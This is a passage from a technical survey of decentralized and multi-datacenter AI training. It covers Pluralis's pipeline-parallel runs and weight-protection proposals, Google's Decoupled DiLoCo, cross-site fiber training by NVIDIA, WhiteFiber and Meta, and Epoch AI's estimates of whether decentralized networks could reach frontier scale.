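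*Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) criticizes the method as intrusive, partly because it needs a modified version of AdamW. Pluralis has since removed that requirement by storing each restricted matrix as a small trainable matrix multiplied by the shared directions, so ordinary AdamW keeps the restricted matrix within those directions. Pluralis has also developed another method for existing open models that lack the restriction. It says this method trains over 40 times faster than uncompressed training on links of about 200 megabits per second.

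### From four cloud regions to open runs

In their largest test, Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 cloud chips in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. Each of its 32 layers was a separate stage, and neighboring stages were always in different regions. Each forward pass therefore crossed between regions 31 times, over links of 60 to 350 megabits per second. Training was as fast as in a single region with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. Without compression, it was 13 times slower.

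Pluralis then opened its training to outsiders. Its *What is Agora?* lists three runs. The table adds a training compute figure for each, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. The size of Pluralis-8B's training text comes from *Agora*, the technical report on that run.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 |
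| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 26 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 |

Pluralis counted more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards in the Node0 run, but the model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the ratio in Google's DiLoCo experiments. Pluralis-13B was a test of new software. Pluralis-8B was the most substantial of the three runs, but it used less than half as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

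Pluralis-8B was split into seven stages. Outsiders could join the middle five, with about 60 of their machines active at a time. Each machine trained its own copy of a stage. Every 20 steps, the copies of each stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background, so averaging all of them took 400 steps. For the same chip capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens per second as a cluster of H100 chips.

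The final training loss was 2.41 after 60,000 steps. A comparison run in one cluster lasted 27,000 steps and had a slightly lower loss over those steps. Both runs used the same compression and averaging, so the gap reflects only the effect of unreliable machines and connections. The comparison does not measure how the restriction to shared directions affected the loss.

*Agora* describes the contributors' chips as predominantly consumer hardware, but many of them were probably in rented servers. The median contributor's machine had a download speed of 703 megabits per second and 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which is more than most home computers have. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own. If they all had the same chips as the machines in the first and last stages, the company supplied about 56% of the computing capacity when the run was at its fastest.

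### Idle chips, latency and departures

A passage occupies only one stage at a time, so a single passage would leave six of the seven stages idle. Pluralis used 745 trainers to keep many passages moving at once. Even so, chips in the middle stages were busy only about 45% of the time, compared with 87% in the first stage and 81% in the last. The last stage was the slowest and limited the speed of the others. Pluralis also gave the middle stages spare capacity so that participants leaving would not slow the run.

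Contributors needed at least 200 megabits per second of bandwidth. More than that made no difference, but latency mattered. Machines with the longest delays processed 58 batches per minute, compared with 98 for those with the shortest, though the distant machines also tended to have slower chips. Pluralis admitted only machines with a round trip of up to 80 milliseconds. In that time, a signal can cover at most 8,000 kilometers of fiber each way, which is enough to cross the Atlantic but not to reach every part of the world.

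In Pluralis-8B, activations went back to the trainer after every stage, so a model with more stages would need more round trips. With 100 stages and 80 milliseconds per round trip, a forward and backward pass would include 16 seconds of network travel. More trainers could keep the chips busy in the meantime, but they would also slow down the shared directory that machines use to find each other. Pluralis-13B tested a new directory and sent activations directly from one machine to the next.

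Contributors' machines joined Pluralis-8B 669 times and left 607 times. If a machine disappears during the forward pass, the trainer can use another copy of the stage, as in SWARM. The backward pass is harder to reroute because the copies differ slightly between averaging rounds, so the gradient is correct only for the copy that did the forward pass. The trainer therefore returns to the same machine and uses another only if that one has left. In a test with a billion-parameter model, choosing the copy at random for every backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

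A new machine needs about seven hours to catch up before its work counts. It receives averaged parameters for 400 steps, then rebuilds Adam's running averages for another 100, at about 50 seconds per step. Most machines must also complete each round of averaging. In another test at a billion parameters, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% did.

The number of copies per stage may be the hardest limit for much larger runs. Pluralis kept its slowest stage at 16 machines because it expected that adding more copies would do more harm, through drift between them, than the extra speed was worth. DiLoCo has the same problem with many replicas. A run with thousands of participants would therefore need either many more stages, which would add round trips, or a better way to keep copies from drifting apart.

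Expert parallelism can also spread a mixture-of-experts model over distant machines, so that no machine needs to hold every expert. Epoch AI cites SPES, a 2025 protocol by Zhang and colleagues, as an example. But if a token's experts are far apart, the data exchange that already strained DeepSeek's cluster has to cross slow links.

### Does anyone hold the whole model?

Pluralis held every layer of Pluralis-8B, although *Agora* states that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and had four machines in each of the others. Its machines also saved copies of their layers every 500 steps. Outsiders could not assemble the model, but only because Pluralis did not share the first and last stages, which contained 12 of the 32 layers.

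In a run without such an owner, a participant could collect the whole model by leaving and rejoining under new names until it had served in every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if each stage has ten copies, an attacker with 1% of the machines would land in any given stage about once in ten random assignments. A few dozen assignments would probably be enough to collect all seven stages of a model like Pluralis-8B. Rejoining was common in the Pluralis-8B run, where 106 of the 208 internet addresses admitted were admitted more than once.

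Long and colleagues propose changing the weights continually so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. Suppose two neighboring stages multiply their input by 2 and then by 3, for a result of 6. The machines running them agree on a random number, such as 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides by it, so the weights become 10 and 0.6 and the result is still 6. If they next pick 4, the weights become 40 and 0.15. An attacker who copied the 10 earlier and the 0.15 now would get 1.5 instead of 6. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the machines delete each matrix after use.

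In tests with models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left perplexity almost the same. Repairing a mix of mismatched layers from the larger model by further training took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. An attacker could therefore save up to 40% of the computation, which would be worth a large sum in a frontier run.

For the claim to hold, several conditions must be met:

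- No person or coalition controls machines in every stage at the same time.
- Nobody, including the organizer, stores matching copies of all stages.
- Machines that leave must wait before rejoining, because neighboring stages know the most recent random matrix.
- Attackers cannot run the same input through the model at two different times, since comparing the activations would reveal how the weights had changed.

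Long and colleagues consider the last attack impractical and easy to prevent. Their experiments simulated all participants on one machine, and they assume that most participants are honest. Their training method also rules out AdamW, which Pluralis-8B used. According to Pluralis' *Overview*, Agora has no defense yet against participants who join to disrupt training. Even if the weights stayed hidden, users could train an imitation on the model's answers.

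### Which country is the model in?

In a DiLoCo run, every country with a participant hosts the whole model. When participants hold only single stages, a country may host some layers and no working model. But each stage has many copies, which makes this less likely than it sounds. Suppose machines get their stages at random, and a country hosts a share q of them. With R copies of each of S stages, the chance that the country hosts at least one copy of every stage is

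(1 − (1 − q)^R)^S

If a model were split into 7 stages with 16 copies each, a country with 5% of the machines would have about a 2% chance of hosting the complete model. A country with 20% of the machines would have an 82% chance, which would fall to about 6% if the model had 100 stages.

In Pluralis-8B, a central service assigned every contributor's machine to a stage. An organizer could just as easily use such a service to ensure that no country had every stage. Authorities who seized all the machines in one country would then get an incomplete model. With the changing weights, they could not later fill the gap with layers from elsewhere. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would also prevent safety researchers from inspecting the weights. These protections would fail if the organizer kept backups of all the stages, as Pluralis did, because the country hosting the backups would have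 the entire model.

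## Google's Decoupled DiLoCo and other companies' training across distant sites

A company that trains a model across its own data centers does not have to pay strangers, check their work or hide the weights from them. It can also give every site a full copy of the model and thousands of chips. Companies spread training across sites because single sites are becoming too small. By 2024 the largest clusters had 100,000 chips, and companies were planning clusters of more than 300,000. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that power, permits and construction times were pushing single-site training to its limits.

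A company can lay enough fiber to keep distant chips synchronized, or it can let the sites train more independently, as Google did with Decoupled DiLoCo, a method it published in April 2026.

### Why failures matter as well as distance

In ordinary data parallelism, every chip waits for all the others at every step, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. The more chips a run uses, the more often this happens. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds.

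Google already had a partial remedy, elastic training, which continues with fewer chips after a failure. But all the chips sit idle while the software detects the failure and rearranges the work. DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo have the same weakness, because their replicas still wait for each other when they synchronize.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* uses terms from database theory to describe a choice among three goals: keeping parameters identical everywhere, running through hardware failures, and running when the network is slow or broken. Ordinary training puts identical parameters above the other two. Decoupled DiLoCo lets the replicas differ for a while so that the healthy ones can continue.

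### Independent replicas and a central synchronizer

Google calls each replica a learner. The learners do not wait for each other, and a separate program, the synchronizer, combines their work. Before training, the engineers divide the model's parameters into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. Training then works as follows:

1. Each replica trains on its own data. After every step, it tells the synchronizer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
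2. At every step, one of the 24 fragments is due. The synchronizer waits until at least K replicas have reported, then fetches that fragment from them. K is called the quorum.
3. The synchronizer combines the replicas' changes to the fragment and applies DiLoCo's outer step with Nesterov momentum.
4. It sends the new fragment to all the replicas. Each one overwrites its own version and keeps training.

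The replicas exchange each fragment once every 24 steps, so H is 24. An exchange can take up to two steps, during which the replicas keep computing. In Streaming DiLoCo, a replica could mix the fragment it received in equal parts with its own more recent version. Google's researchers found that overwriting the local version completely works better with more replicas, probably because a single replica's recent work then matters less.

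In most of the experiments, K was 1, so the synchronizer could go ahead with a single working replica even if the others failed. A replica that missed a few exchanges received the current fragments over the following steps.

The synchronizer stores the parameters and the momentum and does only simple arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary CPUs instead of AI chips. Its work is divided into one part per replica. If a replica fails, its part of the synchronizer keeps running and gives the missing replica a weight of zero.

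### How much each replica counts

Fast replicas process more text between exchanges than slow ones, and a replica that has lost some of its chips processes less text per step. The synchronizer therefore weights each replica's change by

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The first factor measures how much text the replica has processed. The factor in parentheses is the average batch size, and it rewards replicas with larger batches because their gradients contain less noise. Here is an example with three replicas:

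| Replica | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 24 | 1 million | 24 million | 24 | 50% |
| Slower chips | 18 | 1 million | 18 million | 18 | 37.5% |
| Half its chips missing | 24 | 0.5 million | 12 million | 6 | 12.5% |

The table gives the weights with tokens counted in millions. If the weights depended only on the total number of tokens, the last replica's share would be 22%.

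Another problem is that the replicas' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so the synchronizer's average is much shorter than the individual changes. Two changes of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71, and 16 changes of length 1, all at right angles to one another, have an average of length 0.25. This would also explain why the best outer learning rate rose with the number of replicas in Charles and colleagues' experiments.

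Google's researchers corrected for the shrinkage by averaging the changes' directions and lengths separately. In the example with 16 changes, the result keeps a length of 1. They tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, using plain averaging only for the embeddings. The average score rose from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tests and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tests. The benefit was smaller with eight replicas.

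### The grace window

A quorum of 1 keeps the run going, but it can also make the synchronizer act too early. If it moves on as soon as one replica reports, it may combine hardly any of the others' work. Decoupled DiLoCo therefore has a grace window, a short extra wait that uses only spare time:

slack = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

Here τ is the number of steps an exchange can take, which was two in these experiments. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 2 seconds and synchronizing takes 4 seconds. The slack is then 2 × 5 − (2 + 4) = 4 seconds. To be safe, the synchronizer waits for only part of this time, for instance 3 seconds. Replicas that report within those 3 seconds are still included, and no chip has to stop.

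Google tested the grace window by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, with four replicas on TPU v6e chips and four on TPU v5p chips. The slowest replicas were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 of 8 | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
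| 1 of 8 | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Goodput is the share of available computing time that goes into useful training. Waiting for all eight replicas wasted 16% of that time. Waiting for only one wasted none, but the synchronizer usually combined a single replica at a time, and the model was clearly worse. With the grace window, the chips stayed busy, and the scores were close to those of the fully synchronized run.

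Decoupled DiLoCo makes older chips more useful because a company can use them alongside newer ones in the same training run. Companies rarely receive a new generation of chips at all their sites at once.

### What the failure simulations found

Google's researchers used on the order of a thousand chips in their experiments, not a million, and simulated the failures of far larger clusters. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year and that rearranging the work takes tens of seconds.

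| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 replicas | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The percentages are goodput. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a failure interrupts only one replica, so eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total have goodput as high as that of a single elastic cluster of 150,000 chips.

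In Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) compared 88% useful work for the new method with 27% for data parallelism without elasticity. Elastic training, which Google had already described in 2025, reaches 58%. The new method therefore gets about 50% more useful work than elastic training from the same chips.

The advantage also depends on how often chips fail. Lee and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours while training the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, Meta's cluster in Ohio. Later improvements raised the interval to more than 54,000 chip-hours. Google's simulated chips failed about six times as often, once per chip per year (8,760 hours).

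Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million chips. At 54,000 chip-hours per interruption, that cluster would have one every 3.2 minutes. This is close to the rate for Google's simulated cluster of 150,000 chips, where goodput was 88% with elastic training and 98% with eight independent replicas. For a well-maintained cluster of a million chips, the gain from independent replicas might therefore be closer to 11% than to 50%. Meta's pretraining runs have so far had goodput above 85%, though the two companies may measure it slightly differently.

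### Does the model get worse?

To find out how failures affect the model itself, Google's researchers used a program to generate a schedule of failures for 1.2 million chips. They then trained a real model according to that schedule, removing part of the batch whenever a simulated chip failed. Replicas that had been out for a while returned with outdated parameters, as they would in a real cluster.

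The 5-billion-parameter model was a lighter version of Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, and was trained on a trillion tokens of text and image data. With eight replicas and constant failures, it scored 69.8 on the text tests and 58.6 on the image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 when trained using data parallelism without any failures.

Google also compared the methods at three model sizes without failures. Decoupled DiLoCo again had eight replicas.

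| Parameters | Tokens | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, data parallelism | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Google's researchers conclude that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data parallelism at every model size. This is fair for text, but its image scores were lower in all three comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Longer training seems to remove the difference. When they trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism on text (64.9 compared with 64.5) and on images (52.1 compared with 50.6).

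The method also worked for mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. This was not certain in advance because such models need training that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, and each replica could balance only its own tokens.

The 5-billion-parameter models had mixed results after identical further training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the model first trained with data parallelism scored 21.4, while the two first trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 18.6 and 18.3. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the data-parallel model scored 23.8 and the other two scored 35.4 and 28.7. Differences this large in both directions probably come mostly from chance.

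More replicas protect better against failures, but they can lower quality. With no failures, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 33.6 on the image tests with 16 replicas and 37.6 with eight. Google's researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce this loss.

The 5-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Google also trained the same models with data parallelism for comparison, so its evidence is better controlled than either project's, but it comes from smaller runs.

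### Training across four US regions

In a real long-distance test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas across four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. The connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard describes as achievable with existing internet connections between data centers.

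Training was about as fast as with all eight replicas in one data center, because every exchange finished while the chips were computing the next step. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than 20 times slower, according to the announcement.

The factor of 20 is a poor guide to how a company would train a large model. Google's researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because they used only the minimum bandwidth already available, whereas a company planning a large run would reserve more in advance. The useful result is that the sites needed no special network. The researchers published only speed measurements for this run, so the evidence on model quality comes from the other experiments.

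Douillard also states in the announcement that eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 with data parallelism. These figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in which each step takes one second and the chips spend 95% of their time computing. If a step takes five seconds, the requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 gigabits per second.

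Sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers cuts the bandwidth Decoupled DiLoCo needs by about a factor of four. With 16-bit numbers, it would need 3.3 gigabits per second. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated failures, 4-bit numbers raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. Covenant-72B could use 2-bit numbers, probably because of its error feedback.

*A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs* (Reddy, 2026) examines whether DiLoCo could also use less reliable connections. Operators design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. In a simulation with four sites and a very small model, missing 2% of the exchanges raised the loss by 0.8%, which was within the margin of error. But over 1,000 kilometers, accepting 2% downtime let the link carry only 6% more updates. Sending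 each value in 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates the link could carry.

Reddy's compressed format gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scale factor. Training a 70-million-parameter language model failed when one in a million of the bits in those factors was wrong, but much higher error rates in the other bits did little harm early in training. A network for this kind of training can therefore be fairly crude, as long as it discards damaged messages.

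All the sites in Google's test were in the United States, but longer routes to other countries would add little delay. Light takes only about 100 milliseconds to travel through 20,000 kilometers of fiber, enough to reach halfway around the world. An exchange in Decoupled DiLoCo can take as long as two training steps, which would be at least two seconds at the step times in Google's simulations.

### Keeping distant chips in lockstep

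A company that can pay for enough fiber does not need to change the training algorithm much. NVIDIA tested this with version 25.02 of its NeMo training software. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one Chicago data center, and then on the same number of chips split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away.

The two sites together trained at over 96% of the single site's speed. The chips performed 49% of their maximum number of operations, compared with 51% in one data center. A message took 21 milliseconds round trip, about twice the minimum for light in 1,000 kilometers of fiber.

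The software kept tensor and expert parallelism inside each data center and averaged gradients between them. It did so with a hierarchical all-reduce:

1. The chips in each data center add up their gradients. Each chip ends up with the local total for a different slice of the model.
2. Chips with the same slice in different data centers exchange and add their totals.
3. The chips in each data center share the finished slices with one another.

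Each slice crosses the long link only after the site has added up all its local gradients. The software also cuts the messages into small pieces and sends them while the chips are still computing, so most of the delay doesn't slow training.

This method still exchanges the full gradient at every step. For 340 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 5.4 terabits in each direction. Sending it within ten seconds, for example, would require about 540 gigabits per second, over 100 times the bandwidth of the fastest connections in Google's test. The model was 28 times as large as Google's, which explains only part of the difference.

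WhiteFiber now sells such bandwidth to business customers, who can rent chips in two data centers 83 kilometers apart as if they were one cluster, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). The company joined the sites with 12 strands of dark fiber, which is cable leased without the equipment that sends light through it. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software, gives a capacity of 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds.

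At that speed, sending the 43 trillion bits of one data-parallel exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about a third of a second. The 0.9-millisecond delay is close to the physical minimum for 83 kilometers, so a longer link would have a proportionally longer delay.

Equipment makers call these connections "scale-across" networks. NVIDIA sells Ethernet equipment that distributes traffic differently depending on the distance between sites. A company can use the same equipment within and between data centers, and move capacity between the two uses as needed.

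Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites would need links with about 44 times the capacity of WhiteFiber's. Such links would be expensive for most organizations, but would cost little compared with the network's chips and power plants.

Meta's Prometheus takes the same approach over a smaller area. According to Lee and colleagues, it consists of hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings in New Albany, Ohio. Some are older data centers that handled web traffic until two years ago, some are new buildings designed for AI, and others are structures that Meta can put up quickly. Miles of fiber connect the buildings so that they work as a single machine.

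In one type of rack at Prometheus, each chip has a network capacity of 800 gigabits per second, 160 times that of the fastest connection between entire regions in Google's test. Meta can also use this network for kinds of model parallelism that would be impractical over a slow link.

### What companies gain from several sites

The clearest benefit of training across distant sites is that a company can draw power in several places. Both dedicated fiber and Decoupled DiLoCo make this possible. Fiber lets the company keep the familiar training method, but Decoupled DiLoCo needs less bandwidth and tolerates failures better.

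Decoupled DiLoCo can also use chips that would otherwise be idle. Many data centers have more free chips at night, when fewer people use their services. Google simulated this by training a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent replicas and adding others from time to time. The extra replicas were available for half of the total work, which was the same in every test.

When the number of replicas doubled during those periods, training with Decoupled DiLoCo took 75% of the original time. This is the theoretical minimum, because half the work ran at normal speed and half at double speed. With data parallelism, the same additional chips made training 2% slower, because sending the model to them and synchronizing over slow links took more time than they saved. With four times as many replicas during those periods, data parallelism took 80% of the original time and Decoupled DiLoCo took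 62%. The average text scores hardly changed.

Adding a replica is easy because the others keep training in the meantime. The new replica copies the parameters and Adam's running averages from an existing one, stores the updates that arrive during the copying, and applies them afterward. The copy is three times the size of the model and must arrive within 24 steps, so the link needs enough spare capacity to send an eighth of the model's size per step. INTELLECT-1's organizers, by contrast, paused the whole run whenever a new server joined.

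### Why the sites remain large

Training across distant sites doesn't require the sites to be small. If Google divided 1.2 million chips among eight replicas, each replica would have 150,000, more than the largest clusters of 2024. At about a kilowatt per chip, roughly the ratio in Meta's plans for Prometheus, each replica would need around 150 megawatts. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would need an average of about 435 megawatts each.

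A company could make each site smaller by using more replicas, but in Google's test, going from 8 to 16 replicas already lowered the image scores. Even with 16 replicas, a run with a million chips would have 62,500 in each. Dividing one replica among several sites would require fast links between them, because its chips exchange data at every step.

Large sites also suit companies commercially, because companies can share staff, cooling and grid connections among more chips and use the same buildings to serve customers when no training run needs them. These companies are also not trying to hide their sites. Meta has published the location and photographs of Prometheus. A site of this size needs permits and a large electricity supply, so the host government will probably know about it, even if it doesn't know which model the chips are training.

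Splitting a run between two countries would do little to hide it. Each country would host a large data center with a complete copy of the model, though each would see only part of the run's computation. Hiding the run would require many much smaller sites, and therefore far more replicas than Google has tested.

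## Epoch AI's estimate: could small sites together reach frontier scale?

A frontier run on small sites would need thousands of replicas and a huge number of chips. In December 2025, Epoch AI examined both requirements in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* It concluded that slow connections probably won't prevent such a run, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for one this decade.

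### Stacking the savings

Epoch AI started from INTELLECT-1, which used 6 × 10²² FLOP, exchanged updates every 100 steps and sent 8-bit numbers. Sending 4-bit numbers would halve each message, and sending only a quarter of the numbers would cut it by another factor of 4. Ignoring the extra bits needed to identify which numbers were sent, the same connections could then support a model 8 times as large. Training that model on 8 times as much text would take 64 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1.

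INTELLECT-1's servers also stopped for about 7 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing. If they exchanged updates in the background, Epoch AI estimates, the model could be twice as large again, for another factor of 4 in computation. Multiplied together, these savings would allow a run of

6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or more than twice the computation behind the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

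This multiplication is too generous. In a footnote on background exchange, Epoch AI points out that a larger model needs a larger cluster, which leaves less computing time between exchanges. If the model grows by a factor of n, that time shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. But the first step, from 1 to 8 times the size, leaves this effect out. With all the savings applied at once, the exchange just fits into the computing time when

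38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7 × n ÷ 8

This gives a model about 9 times as large as INTELLECT-1, rather than 16 times, and a training run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A longer run or less frequent exchanges would raise the limit again.

Researchers have tested some of these savings together. Covenant-72B combined rare exchanges, sparse updates and 2-bit numbers in a model of 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues compare it with an earlier SparseLoCo run, in which 15 participants trained a model of 8 billion parameters, computing for 4.5 minutes and communicating for 12 seconds. The larger model needed 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the share of time spent computing fell only from 95.7% to 94.5%. Google has combined background exchange with 4-bit numbers, but only in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

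Savings that work separately can also interfere with each other. *LACCO* (2026) tested several ways of exchanging updates in the background, using a 134-million-parameter model. One of them, Eager DiLoCo, lets each replica use its own latest change while it waits for the average. Its loss was close to DiLoCo's with two replicas (2.946 versus 2.941) but higher with 16 (3.445 versus 3.143). A replica's own change makes up half of the average when there are two replicas, but only a sixteenth when there are 16. LACCO's own method avoids this problem and reached a loss of 3.154 with 16 replicas, so background exchange can work with more replicas if the method is suitable.

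To judge the loss of quality, Epoch AI placed INTELLECT-1 on its index of model capabilities. It scored about 98, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period with similar training compute. This comparison is weak evidence because the Qwen model specializes in programming and was trained on different data.

Experiments with a few large sites have had mixed results. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the company Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion parameters on clusters in the United States and Asia, about 14,500 kilometers apart. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection linked the sites, and the model did slightly better than the company's baseline. Another experiment, across three supercomputers, produced a worse model than centralized training.

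### From 8 replicas to 10,000

More replicas make training less efficient. From Charles and colleagues' measurements, Epoch AI inferred that going from one replica to eight costs as much quality as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Eight is three doublings of one, so each doubling costs a factor of 1.5^(1/3), or about 1.145. Reaching 10,000 replicas takes 13.3 doublings:

1.145^13.3 ≈ 6

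Under the rule, a run with M replicas needs about M^0.195 times as much computation as a centralized run of the same quality, so a run with 10,000 replicas would need six times as much.

The measurements cover three doublings, and the extrapolation adds more than ten. It also assumes the penalty is the same for every doubling, but in the data the penalty grows. In Charles and colleagues' 2.4-billion-parameter model, going from one replica to two raised the loss by 0.3%, from two to four by 0.4%, and from four to eight by 0.8%. The small model in *LACCO* shows the same pattern, with the loss rising 0.7% from two replicas to four, 2.3% from four to eight, and 3.8% from eight to 16.

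Horoi and colleagues' test with 128 replicas provides a check much further out. DiLoCo's loss was 16.5% higher than that of data parallelism. According to Charles and colleagues' formula, loss falls with model size to the power of 0.0985, and computation grows with the square of model size. The extra computation needed to make up for the loss is then a factor of

1.165^(2 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ 22

| Replicas | Extra computation by Epoch AI's rule | Derived from measured losses |
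|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5× | 1.35× (2.4 billion parameters) to over 2× (35 million) |
| 128 | 2.6× | 22× with DiLoCo, 6.5× with IsoLoCo (178 million parameters) |
| 10,000 | 6× | No measurement |

The figures for 128 replicas are rough because they apply one team's formula to another team's model. They also come from a very small model, and the penalty for eight replicas shrinks as models grow.

A larger model would still get noisy gradients from small batches, though. Splitting even DeepSeek-V3's largest batches among 10,000 replicas would give each replica 6,300 tokens per step, not much more than the 4,000 in the test with 128 replicas. Larger batches would help, and DiLoCo works well with them, but nobody has tested how large they can get. The factor of 6 could be too high or too low, but the evidence on small models suggests that it is too low.

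The number of replicas a run needs depends on the size of its sites. Covenant-72B had 6,190 rounds of 20 minutes each, with an average of 16.9 participants. If each participant had eight chips, a chip performed about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second while computing. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 24,000 chips in one place. Dividing those chips among small sites creates more replicas, which increases the computation the run needs and therefore requires still more sites. The next table accounts for this feedback using Epoch AI's rule.

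| Chips per site | Sites if there were no penalty | Sites with the penalty | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 52 | 52,000 |
| 100 | 240 | 920 | 92,000 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 21,000 | 170,000 |

The table assumes one replica per site. Nearby sites with fast connections could share a replica, and so could participants who each train part of the model, as in Pluralis-8B. An organizer could also run the smaller network for longer instead of adding sites.

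### A thousandfold gap

Epoch AI was more worried about the supply of chips. By its count, the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, over 300 times as fast.

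Decentralized runs had grown much faster than frontier runs, however. Epoch AI put their growth at about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would close by a factor of 4 every year:

years to catch up = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI itself estimates that catching up would take five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000. The growth rate is also uncertain, because Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. That works out to 20-fold a year if the increase took 4.4 years, but only 14-fold if it took five. At 14-fold, catching up would take more than six and a half years.

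Neither trend can continue that long. Five years of 20-fold growth would multiply the largest decentralized run by 3.2 million, to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Unless runs became longer, the network would have to be 3.2 million times as fast as Templar. Epoch AI estimated that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Even if that growth continued for five years, the network would need more than twice the world's total capacity, and the frontier site, growing 5-fold a year, would need over four fifths of it. The catch-up date therefore only describes how fast the gap was closing in 2025. A forecast would require an estimate of how many chips a decentralized network could attract.

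### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

Epoch AI looked for answers in earlier networks. The largest volunteer computing project was Folding@home, in which people's computers simulate the movements of proteins for drug research. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. At that speed for 100 days, it could do

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

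This is similar to the computation used to train the frontier models of 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4. But Folding@home's computers worked on separate simulations and did not have to exchange updates. Folding@home's peak speed was also less than three times Templar's.

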